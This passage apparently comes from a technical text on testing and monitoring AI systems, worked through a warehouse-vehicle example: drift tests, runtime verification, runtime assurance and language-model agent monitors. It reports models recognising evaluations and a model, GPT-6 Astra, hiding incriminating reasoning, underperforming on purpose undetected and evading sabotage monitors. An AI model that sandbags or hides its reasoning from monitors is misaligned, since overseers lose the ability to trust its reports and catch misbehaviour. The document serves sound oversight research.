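### Why a fixed test cannot detect drift

A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input. If it passes a fixed set of 200 pictures on Monday, it will pass on Tuesday unless something in the machine has changed. The fixed set is therefore good for detecting corruption, but passing it a thousand times is no better evidence of accuracy than passing it once. Because the pictures stay the same, the score also doesn't measure how well the network handles new inputs, such as the padded coats that appear in winter.

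To detect drift, the owner needs fresh pictures. Each week, staff could go through the video that the vehicles store temporarily and pick 500 pictures that show a person, taking no more than one from any crossing. They should choose by eye, because the network's detections leave out everyone it missed. The network might normally detect the person in 98 per cent of single pictures and still miss only one person in 1,000 encounters, because the vehicle takes ten pictures a second and has many chances to detect each person.

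The expected score is 490, but the actual score varies by chance. If each picture has an independent 2 per cent chance of a miss, the probability of exactly *k* misses is C(500, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(500 − *k*), where C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures from 500. Summing this from *k* = 18 to 500 gives the probability that a healthy network scores 482 or less. The same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.02 and 0.95 in place of 0.98 gives the probability of catching a fall in accuracy to 95 per cent.

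| Alarm at this score or lower | False alarm, accuracy still 98% | Catches a fall to 97% | Catches a fall to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 | 0.7% | 17.7% | 91.4% |
| 482 | 1.3% | 24.9% | 94.4% |
| 483 | 2.6% | 33.4% | 96.6% |

With the alarm at 482, a weekly test would raise a false alarm about once every 75 weeks, which most owners could tolerate. It would have a 94.4 per cent chance of catching a fall to 95 per cent in the first week. It is poor at catching smaller falls, although comparing scores over many weeks would help.

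A small fall in overall accuracy can hide a large fall in a particular group. Suppose one picture in twenty shows a dark padded coat, and accuracy on those pictures drops to 78 per cent while the rest stay at 98. Overall accuracy is then 97 per cent, and the overall test has a one-in-four chance of detecting the fall. If staff instead test 100 pictures of padded coats and set the alarm at 94 or fewer correct, the false-alarm rate is 1.5 per cent and the test will almost certainly catch the problem. However, someone must first suspect that padded coats are causing errors.

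The labels also need to be accurate, because the expected score is only eight pictures away from the alarm threshold, and five wrong labels could use up more than half of that margin. A second person should check every picture where the network's answer differs from the label, plus a sample of those where they match.

### Tests that developers never see

Developers who can see a test will fit their system to it, even if they are honest and never train on the test pictures. Suppose they build twenty versions of the network, all with a true accuracy of 98 per cent, and release whichever scores best on the same 500 pictures. That version will score about 99.1 per cent on average, by luck alone. An owner who took that figure as the expected accuracy would set the alarm threshold too high and wrongly conclude that the network had deteriorated as soon as it arrived.

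Testers hold back a set of test pictures that developers never see and use it only on the version the developers have chosen. The set still becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers learn something from each reported score, and after enough rounds of revision they will have indirectly fitted their network to the hidden pictures. Testers can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail for each broad category and by replacing part of the set with new pictures from the field.

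A high score on one task does not show whether a system can adapt to others. Porter and colleagues warn that a system over-optimised for one task can be harder to upgrade or transfer to a related one, and they want testers to measure flexibility as well as performance. A withheld set for the warehouse could include pictures from another site, to show how much the network depends on the warehouse's own lighting and floor.

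The owner also has to decide who repeats which tests after a change. Researchers at IDA have proposed three tiers of recertification, carried out by the unit that uses the system, by experts, and by the programme responsible for it. In the warehouse, site staff could recertify a vehicle after fitting a camera of the same model, using the built-in test and the dummy. A new glass partition would change the test's correct answers, so an expert would have to write new ones. A retrained network would go back to the programme for the withheld test. If site staff could not recertify vehicles themselves, routine repairs would wait for specialists and staff would be tempted to skip the tests. The programme's tier ensures that someone examines the whole system after a change that affects all of it.

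A system that passes its tests need not regain every function at once. Porter and colleagues propose clearing it for low-risk tasks first, and compare this to the training of medical residents, who are supervised less as they show competence. A retrained vehicle, for example, might start at walking pace in a quiet aisle.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A language model can get worse even when its weights (its numerical settings) don't change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software and servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

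On 5 August, the system began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, a programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too.

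On 25 August, engineers introduced a second bug by misconfiguring servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected how the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one, usually at random from the likelier ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because different steps worked at different numerical precision and identified different tokens as the most probable. They added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This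 shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut and whether debugging tools were on.

That last detail makes a known-answer test harder to design, because a prompt sent by itself, on a machine with debugging tools on, could pass every time and still fail in service. But the shortcut gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers had a trustworthy reference. They could compare outputs against it under realistic loads, just as the warehouse vehicle compares its outputs with those of a healthy copy.

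Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation until late in the month, and the mixture of symptoms did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

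The misrouting produced only a small signal for tests to detect. Suppose the right servers would score 80 per cent on a benchmark and the wrong ones 60. Misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the average score by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 1.3 points. Even at the peak of 16 per cent, the score would fall by only 3.2 points. A tester looking for individual bad responses would need about 370 separate conversations for a 95 per cent chance that at least one reached a wrong server, and would then have to recognise the bad response.

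Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, promised better tools for investigating user feedback, and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation. Testing in production seems the most important of these changes, because a test sent directly to a healthy server cannot find a routing error.

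The case also supports keeping human reports as a source of evidence. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and was seeing no ongoing problems. An entry ten minutes earlier added that one of the bugs also affected an older model, Opus 3. According to the postmortem, user reports led engineers to discover this.

### Checking which model a supplier is running

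Anthropic could inspect its own servers, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot fingerprint the weights to check whether the supplier has compressed the model to save money or replaced it with another version.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a service is running the model it claims to offer. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. If answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do, the service is probably not running the reference model in its original form. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting the alterations the researchers tried. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's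 Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 differed from the reference.

A difference is not necessarily a defect. For example, a supplier may have added a hidden watermark to the text without making the answers worse. Those services have also had two years to change, so the count is weak evidence about today's market. The method is harder to apply to a model with unpublished weights, because the customer has no reference copy. The customer can instead compare later answers with ones saved on the day of acceptance. This may reveal a change but cannot show that the model was sound to begin with.

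Later work has made such checks cheaper and exposed their limits. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and track the probabilities that the service reports for it, which costs little enough to repeat often. This works only if the supplier discloses those probabilities. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting subtle changes and the substitution of another model for only some requests. Anthropic's routing bug caused the same kind of substitution by accident, and at 0.8 per cent of requests an outside customer would have been very unlikely to detect it with such tests.

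### When a system recognises the test

All these tests assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption with software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. Regulators exposed this in 2015. The warehouse's person detector has no such software, but its designer should still ensure that the surrounding code does not treat stored pictures differently, for instance by giving the network more time to process them.

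A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Newer models may well do better. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot easily rule that out.

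OpenAI's work on production evaluations (2025) partly addresses this problem. Its researchers take real conversations, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last answer and have a new model write its own. Because the prompts come from real conversations, they resemble real use. Engineers could replay last month's requests to the warehouse dispatcher and examine the routes that a new version would choose.

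Replay is less convincing when the model acts through tools. If the dispatcher asks for a map that the old model never requested, the engineers must invent a reply, and an unrealistic one may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Most samples will not include rare emergencies, so testing for those still requires artificial cases. Recorded requests also don't come with correct answers, so a person or another system must still judge whether each new response is right.

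## Software that observes each decision

A monitor is software that observes an AI system while the system runs. It has to judge each decision without being given the correct answer, as engineers do when they replay recorded requests. It can check the system's inputs, internal states, outputs or effects in the world.

A warehouse vehicle could use all four kinds of check, which cover input conditions, internal states, outputs and effects. A light meter beside the camera could show that an aisle is darker than any training picture. A program could compare the network's internal numbers with those from training. Another program could reject outputs in which a detected person jumps five metres between pictures taken a tenth of a second apart. A laser scanner and a wheel-speed sensor could measure how close the vehicle is to something solid and how fast it is going.

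*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these positions for aircraft. A monitor that receives only inputs needs a model of how the component turns them into outputs, which engineers rarely have for a learned network. A monitor that receives only outputs needs a test for whether an output is safe, but "no person" is safe only if the aisle is empty. The effects of an output are easier to judge but leave less time to respond. If a scanner first detects a worker half a metre ahead of a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second, a quarter of a second remains before a collision.

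### Turning a rule into a monitor

Checking is simplest when someone can state the rule exactly. In runtime verification, an engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, and a program translates it into a monitor. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart contrast this with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system in advance and so needs a complete description of the system. A runtime monitor checks only the run in progress, so it can't show whether other runs follow the rule, but it works on systems whose inner workings nobody can describe.

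Take this rule for the warehouse: if a person is within 3 metres, the vehicle's speed must fall below 0.5 metres a second within one second. The engineer first reduces the sensor readings, ten times a second, to two statements that are either true or false. *Near* means that a person is within 3 metres, and *slow* means that the speed is below 0.5 metres a second. The rule becomes

G (*near* → F[0, 1 s] *slow*)

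where G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 1 s] means "at some moment between now and one second from now".

A machine with twelve states can check this formula. It starts idle. When a reading is *near* but not *slow*, it begins a count at zero, and each later reading that is not *slow* adds one. A *slow* reading returns it to idle. If the count reaches ten, a full second has passed and the machine reports a violation. One count is enough, even if the person stays near for many readings, because the oldest reading has the earliest deadline and a single *slow* reading meets the requirement for all of them.

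Suppose a vehicle is moving at 2 metres a second when a person comes within 3 metres, and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage. Healthy brakes, which slow it by 2 metres a second every second, bring it down to 0.4 metres a second at the deadline, so it passes on the last possible reading. Worn brakes, which slow it by only 1.5 metres a second every second, leave it at 0.8 metres a second, and the monitor reports a violation. The owner learns that the brakes need attention without anyone being hurt or even noticing a problem.

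The monitors that Bauer and colleagues construct give a verdict as early as logic alone allows. In this example the verdict comes at the tenth reading, because the formula allows a vehicle to lose all its speed in the last tenth of a second, even though this is physically impossible. If the brakes cannot remove more than 2 metres a second every second, a vehicle still at full speed after 0.3 seconds will be doing at least 0.6 metres a second at the deadline, so a monitor with this fact built in can report the violation 0.7 seconds sooner. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), develop the general method, in which the monitor checks only continuations that a model of the system permits.

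Writing the rule is harder than it looks. A vehicle could satisfy the formula above without staying slow, by braking to 0.4 metres a second, speeding up for half a second and dipping again. If the designer wants the vehicle to stay slow while the person is near, the formula should require *slow* at every moment when *near* has been true for the whole of the last second. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls specifying the requirement the biggest bottleneck in using runtime verification. It also points out that the method does not suit rules whose violation would be unacceptable even if detected, because the harm may already be done by then.

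The monitor's effectiveness also depends on the source of *near*. If the person detector supplies it, *near* is false whenever the network misses someone, and the rule holds automatically. The monitor would then catch worn brakes but none of the fleet's ten daily misses. The distance has to come from another source, such as the laser scanner, which can report a solid object without recognising it as a person.

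### What no finite observation can settle

Some rules never get a true or false verdict, even with perfect sensors, because a monitor observes only the part of a run that has already happened. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A rule is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. The braking rule stays inconclusive unless the vehicle breaks it, which makes it false, because the vehicle could always break it later. The monitor can still judge each encounter within a second. The rule "The vehicle will reach its charger" becomes true when the vehicle arrives, and it is inconclusive until then because the vehicle might still get there.

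No finite record can prove or disprove the requirement "Every vehicle that requests a repair will eventually get one." Someone may still answer a request that has waited a month, and a perfect record so far does not cover the next request. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, arrange such properties in a hierarchy according to what a finite observation can establish about them. The practical remedy is usually to set a deadline. If repairs must happen within four hours, every request can be judged, but a repair after five hours counts as a failure.

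A monitor can also miss faults because it observes only part of the system. Bollig describes systems in which a faulty run looks exactly like a healthy one to the observer, so no monitor could tell them apart. For example, the network's output for the man behind the cardboard is the same as for an empty aisle. In other systems the fault eventually shows, but there is no limit on how long that takes. If a vehicle's emergency brake fails, nothing may reveal it until the vehicle needs that brake. A scheduled test of the brake would limit the delay, so both the monitor and the built-in test are needed.

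### R2U2 and the requirement not to disturb

A monitor can cause harm by slowing or altering the system it watches. Suppose the warehouse network takes 90 milliseconds to process a picture and a new one arrives every 100. A monitor that used 15 milliseconds of the same processor's time per picture would raise the total to 105. The vehicle would fall another picture behind every two seconds, and unless it dropped pictures, it would soon be braking based on people's earlier positions.

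In 2013, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center began building a monitor around this concern, called R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit). The paper *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) defines being unobtrusive as leaving the system's behaviour and timing unchanged, not endangering its certification, and staying within its limits on size, weight, power and bandwidth. How R2U2 meets these conditions depends on the aircraft. The Swift, an uncrewed aircraft, already had its flight certification, so R2U2 could only read from its data bus, the shared line over which the onboard computers exchange messages. On another NASA platform, R2U2 could also publish its verdicts on the bus.

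R2U2 can run on a separate chip with reconfigurable circuits, where it takes no processor time from the flight software. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a similar arrangement, in which a passive monitor outside the target system reads the traffic on its bus. But an isolated monitor can check only what the system sends over a channel the monitor can reach. Rozier and Schumann report that the connection's bandwidth had historically been the limiting factor.

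R2U2 runs two checkers for each formula. One reports true or false as soon as it has enough data to decide. The other reports true, false or "maybe" at every clock tick, so a missing report means the monitor has stopped. Different faults can violate overlapping sets of formulas, so a further layer uses the verdicts to estimate the probability of each possible cause.

The team tested R2U2 on a fault that had grounded the Swift for 48 hours. A configuration mismatch was overflowing a buffer, which corrupted a growing share of the data from the magnetometer, an instrument that measures the Earth's magnetic field. The rules were simple: about 64 packets should arrive each second, bad packets should appear no more than once every 30 seconds, and the magnetometer should register movement when the aircraft turns. Using the recorded data, R2U2 diagnosed the fault in real time. This is encouraging,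 but the engineers already knew about the fault when they wrote the rules. A fairer trial would use faults they had not seen.

R2U2 has since run on a wide range of aircraft, spacecraft and robots, according to Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) in *R2U2 Playground*. They warn that the usefulness of such monitors depends heavily on correct configuration, and they built a visual tool to help users configure them.

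### Unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

The vehicle uses a learned network to detect people because nobody can write a formula for whether a picture contains a person. For such components, engineers use monitors that estimate whether the network is likely to be wrong.

One type of observer detects unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs. The network summarises each picture as a few hundred or a few thousand internal numbers. Engineers store these numbers for the training pictures, and the observer measures how far each new picture's numbers are from the closest stored sets. Engineers might set a limit on this distance so that 99 per cent of ordinary pictures fall within it. At ten pictures a second, the remaining 1 per cent would still cause a false warning every ten seconds on average, so the vehicle should wait for several warnings in a row. Another method uses a second network trained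 to compress pictures and rebuild them. This network rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar input.

The other type looks for low confidence. A person detector typically gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and reports those above a threshold, say 0.5. A monitor can watch for candidates just below the threshold, because a score of 0.4 in the middle of the aisle deserves some caution. Engineers can also train five networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Neither method helps if all the networks are confidently wrong, and if the detector overlooks a person completely, there may be no candidate to score.

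Fenn and colleagues doubt that such monitors can meet aviation's standards. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, so they are open to the same doubts as the component they check. Specifying a monitor is even harder for inputs that look familiar but that the network gets wrong, because these errors are by nature unexpected.

They see more promise in a separate sensor for conditions that engineers already know to be bad for the network, like the warehouse's light meter. Critics of this design, whom they cite, argue that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system, which will always be better equipped to perceive its surroundings. This objection seems weak for the light meter, which only has to establish that the aisle is dark, not find people better than the network does. But the meter covers only one cause of failure, which someone must first have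 discovered.

### Novelty is not the same as error

For years researchers mostly scored these monitors on how well they separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin and colleagues argued that monitors should instead be scored on whether they reject the network's actual errors, since a network can get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. Their experiments on standard image datasets showed that an excellent score for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best such score was not necessarily the best at catching errors.

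This can happen with the winter coats. The fleet misses 19.5 people on a winter day, and 10 of them are among the 500 in padded coats. Suppose one monitor flags every encounter with someone in a padded coat and no others, while another flags fewer encounters but selects them better.

| Monitor | Coats flagged | All encounters flagged | Misses caught, of 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty monitor | 500 of 500 | 500 | 10 (51%) |
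| Error monitor | 60 of 500 | 100 | 15 (77%) |

The novelty monitor scores perfectly by the old measure, but 98 per cent of its warnings concern people whom the network detected, and it catches barely half the misses. The error monitor is much more useful, although it scores very badly by the old measure. To score it properly, the owner needs to know which encounters the network missed, and that information is scarce. This probably explains some of the appeal of novelty scores, which a researcher can test just by mixing in pictures from another collection.

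Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), found that detectors relying on a classifier's own uncertainty or internal numbers are poor even at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate them, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture has the features it uses to identify cats. Larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove the problem. A designer can still use such a detector to trigger saving a clip or slowing down, but should not claim that the network is right whenever the detector raises no alarm.

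### Handing over control

A vehicle a second away from a collision cannot wait for a supervisor to act on a warning. Runtime assurance instead hands control to a simpler component. It grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could try out advanced control software without trusting it.

The complex component, here the warehouse network and its planner, proposes each command. The monitor uses its own trusted inputs to check whether the vehicle would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. If so, a switch passes the command to the motors. If not, the switch blocks the command and connects a backup controller, which in the warehouse brakes in a straight line. The backup can be crude because it only has to reach a safe state.

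The monitor must switch to the backup while there is still enough time and distance for the backup to work. Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage and then slow the vehicle by 2 metres a second every second, and the scanner may be wrong by 0.1 metres. At a speed of *v* metres a second, the vehicle travels 0.3 × *v* metres before braking begins and *v*² ÷ 4 metres while braking. If a person is walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second, the gap also shrinks by 1.5 × (0.3 + *v* ÷ 2) metres. The reserve is the sum of these distances plus the scanner's error, and the monitor must switch before the gap falls below it.

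| Vehicle's speed | Reserve if the person stands still | Reserve if the person walks towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.70 m | 3.65 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.85 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.31 m | 1.14 m |

At full speed, the reserve for an approaching person is more than the 3 metres in the earlier rule, whose author presumably assumed the person would be standing still. A vehicle with working brakes could obey that rule and still touch someone. In the one second allowed for slowing, the vehicle would travel 1.36 metres and the person 1.5, leaving 14 centimetres between them while both are still moving.

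Assuming that everyone is walking towards the vehicle is safe but disruptive, because the fleet would brake for every worker within 3.65 metres. A better backup might first halve the speed, which halves the reserve, and stop only if the gap keeps closing. The designer also has to decide when to give control back. If that happened as soon as the gap grew by a centimetre, the vehicle would keep switching between the two controllers, so the monitor should require a clear margin for a second or two first. Fenn and colleagues note that the switching can itself become a safety concern, especially if the backup runs often.

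ASTM International, a standards body, turned this arrangement into a standard practice, F3269. The 2017 version applied to uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened it to aircraft systems containing complex functions. The standard describes how to bound the behaviour of a function that engineers cannot certify by ordinary means, using monitors, a switch and recovery functions that they can certify. The designer still has to work out the boundary for each particular aircraft.

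### A fielded case in the F-16

The best-known success of this approach guards against human error. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, performs that manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

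Its designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order explains why it acts so late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that interrupted them. The system continually recalculates the recovery manoeuvre, so it can wait until nearly the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work.

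In May 2016, a trainee pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived at more than 1,000 kilometres an hour until the system pulled it up. According to published counts, the system had saved at least ten pilots by 2021. This evidence is unusually good for a safety monitor because the flight recordings show an unresponsive pilot, ground ahead and an automatic recovery. However, the counts exclude crashes that the system failed to prevent.

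"Too close" is harder to define in the warehouse than it was for the F-16. The aircraft's designers could use a terrain map, the aircraft's position and its known performance, but workers move and no map shows them. Fenn and colleagues call the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, but they are much less sure about learned functions. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the highest, to E. If the monitor, switch and backup meet level A, current practice allows the function they protect to drop to level C. The monitor must then detect every failure of that function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Isolating the monitor can probably meet the second condition. It is unclear whether anyone can meet the first for a neural network, or whether the network could reach even level C.

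### What runtime assurance costs

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software, meaning one that always responds the same way to the same situation. According to the guidebook, the method is useful mainly for testing, because a trusted wrapper lets testers try any algorithm that fits the interface, and push it harder, without risking the vehicle.

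The guidebook also lists drawbacks. The monitor and its responses make the design more complex and need computing power, and observing a running system usually slows it a little. The wrapper needs its own verification, because a faulty one can stop a healthy vehicle or fail to stop a dangerous one. The most serious difficulty is defining the safety boundary, which has many dimensions and which the monitor has to check in real time.

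The warehouse table covers only the vehicle's speed and the person's, but the load, the slope of the floor, the state of the tyres and the number of people nearby also matter. With ten levels for each of these six variables, the table would need a million entries. A wet patch that halves the brakes' effect raises the full-speed reserve for an approaching person from 3.65 metres to 6.15, and the monitor will still use the old figure unless a sensor detects the water. The designer can assume a wet floor everywhere, which is safe but slows the fleet, or measure the floor, which adds another sensor that can fail.

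The guidebook suggests that machine learning may help the monitor to recognise anomalies. This fits poorly with the wrapper's purpose, because a learned detector's errors are at least as hard to predict as those of the network it monitors, even though the detector may well be deterministic. If a designer uses one, it should only be able to make the vehicle more cautious, and the simple distance check should apply regardless of the detector's output.

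### Monitors for language-model agents

The warehouse dispatcher's commands can send a vehicle into an aisle where people are working, even though the dispatcher doesn't drive the vehicles itself. A monitor can read the dispatcher's actions, written outputs or reasoning, and people can say more precisely what is wrong with some of these than with others.

Actions can be checked most exactly, since a tool call has a name and definite details. The rule "The dispatcher may not send a vehicle into a closed aisle until a manager has approved it" has the same form as an example from Bauer and colleagues, in which nothing bad may happen before a program has been initialised. The monitor returns false if the command comes first, true if the approval comes first, and inconclusive until one of them happens. It must restart with each closure, or an approval given for last week's closure would also count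 for today's. This check doesn't require understanding language, but it cannot determine whether a permitted command was sensible.

For outputs in ordinary language, such as a message telling workers that an aisle is safe, developers commonly use another model as the monitor. It receives the text with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or verdict. It can detect problems that nobody has put into a formula, but it also makes mistakes, which may be the same as those of the model it checks.

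A monitor can review finished conversations or hold each action until it is cleared. Reviewing afterwards can reveal a pattern across many harmless-looking steps, but cannot undo them. Holding actions can prevent harm but causes delay, so it is sensible to hold only the few that are hard to reverse, such as moving a vehicle near people, and review the rest afterwards. The designer also needs a fallback for when the monitor stops an action. A vehicle can brake, but an agent stopped halfway through rerouting fifty vehicles may leave them worse placed than either the old plan or the new one would have. A fixed table of safe routes could serve as the dispatcher's backup.

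A monitor that reads the model's chain of reasoning may catch a bad plan before the model issues any command. This depends on the model writing down what matters, which the models in Anthropic's experiments with hints often failed to do.

### A model whose reasoning became harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease "substantial"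 and reports it across most lengths of output.

OpenAI says the evidence that Astra can evade monitors came largely from tests in which it was told to do so. Overall, the company's alignment evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and researchers saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning. These points reduce the immediate worry but do not fully explain the decrease in monitorability. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the decrease also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which measure how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour its written reasoning contains.

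Lower monitorability also makes other encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or more of its misbehaviour may have gone undetected. If a monitor that relied on written reasoning caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as a check of what the agents did to the files, could distinguish between the two explanations.

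OpenAI still monitors complete sequences of Astra's internal work, including the reasoning. It has also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data repeatedly through the same layers of the network, so that a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several outside safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning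 monitorable.

No such standard protects the warehouse's owner today, and a supplier could replace the dispatcher's model in an ordinary update with one whose reasoning is harder to read. The owner should therefore treat the written reasoning as an extra source of warnings and never as a reason to allow an action. The check on closed aisles uses only the command and the approval, so it would work just as well with a model that wrote no reasoning.

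## Detecting gradual deterioration from recorded data

A monitor that checks one decision at a time can pass every decision while the system gets worse. The warehouse's dusty lenses, for example, cut the average first-detection distance from 6.0 metres to 5.2 over six weeks. If single detections typically vary by about a metre either side of the average, because people come round corners or stand in shadow, a detection at 5.2 metres is unremarkable on any day. But the fleet records nearly 10,000 first detections a day, so the daily average would vary by chance by only about a centimetre, and a fall of 13 centimetres in a week would be obvious.

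This check needs no ground truth, because the distances are already recorded, but it leaves out everyone the network never detected. If dust turned some late detections into complete misses, the shortest distances would drop out of the average, which could then improve. The owner also has to track the miss rate, which is much harder to measure.

### Changed inputs and changed errors

Inputs are plentiful and errors are hard to find, so many drift detectors only compare recent inputs with older ones. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each category of input, the engineer multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls it the most common monitoring metric in financial services, where a value above 0.2 typically counts as a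 significant shift.

Suppose the share of workers in high-visibility vests rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and the network detects people equally well with and without vests. Separately, suppose the network misses people in the padded coats once in every 50 encounters with them, and these encounters rise from one in 200 of all encounters in autumn to one in 20 in winter.

| Change in clothing | PSI | Misses a day, before | Misses a day, after |
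|---|---|---|---|
| Vests, 20% to 50% | 0.42 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded coats, 0.5% to 5% | 0.11 | 11 | 19.5 |

The index raises an alarm over the harmless vests but not over the coats. Errors can also rise when the inputs hardly change, as with the glass partition. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this with a simulated mental-health classifier that gradually got worse. Comparisons of its 22 input features produced sporadic alerts that did not follow the size of the drift, and another input check never triggered.

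Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argued that a warning system should ignore harmless shifts and respond only when a chosen measure of error rises by more than a stated tolerance. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Of the alterations they tried, only shifting the digit's position consistently and seriously harmed its performance, although that change looked the mildest to a person.

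### Safety performance indicators

Choosing what to track is easier if the designer has written down why the system is supposed to be safe. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US standards body UL first published in 2020, requires this in the form of a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an "assurance case" for US defence systems in almost the same terms.

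A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurable condition attached to a claim in that argument. If the measurement breaches its threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, the warehouse's safety case might claim that vehicles detect people early enough to stop gently, and the indicator might be an average first-detection distance of at least 5.5 metres. Dust would push the average below that in the fourth week. Another claim might be that the site has no glass partitions beside the aisles, with a monthly inspection as the indicator. This indicator checks an assumption about the building rather than the network's performance.

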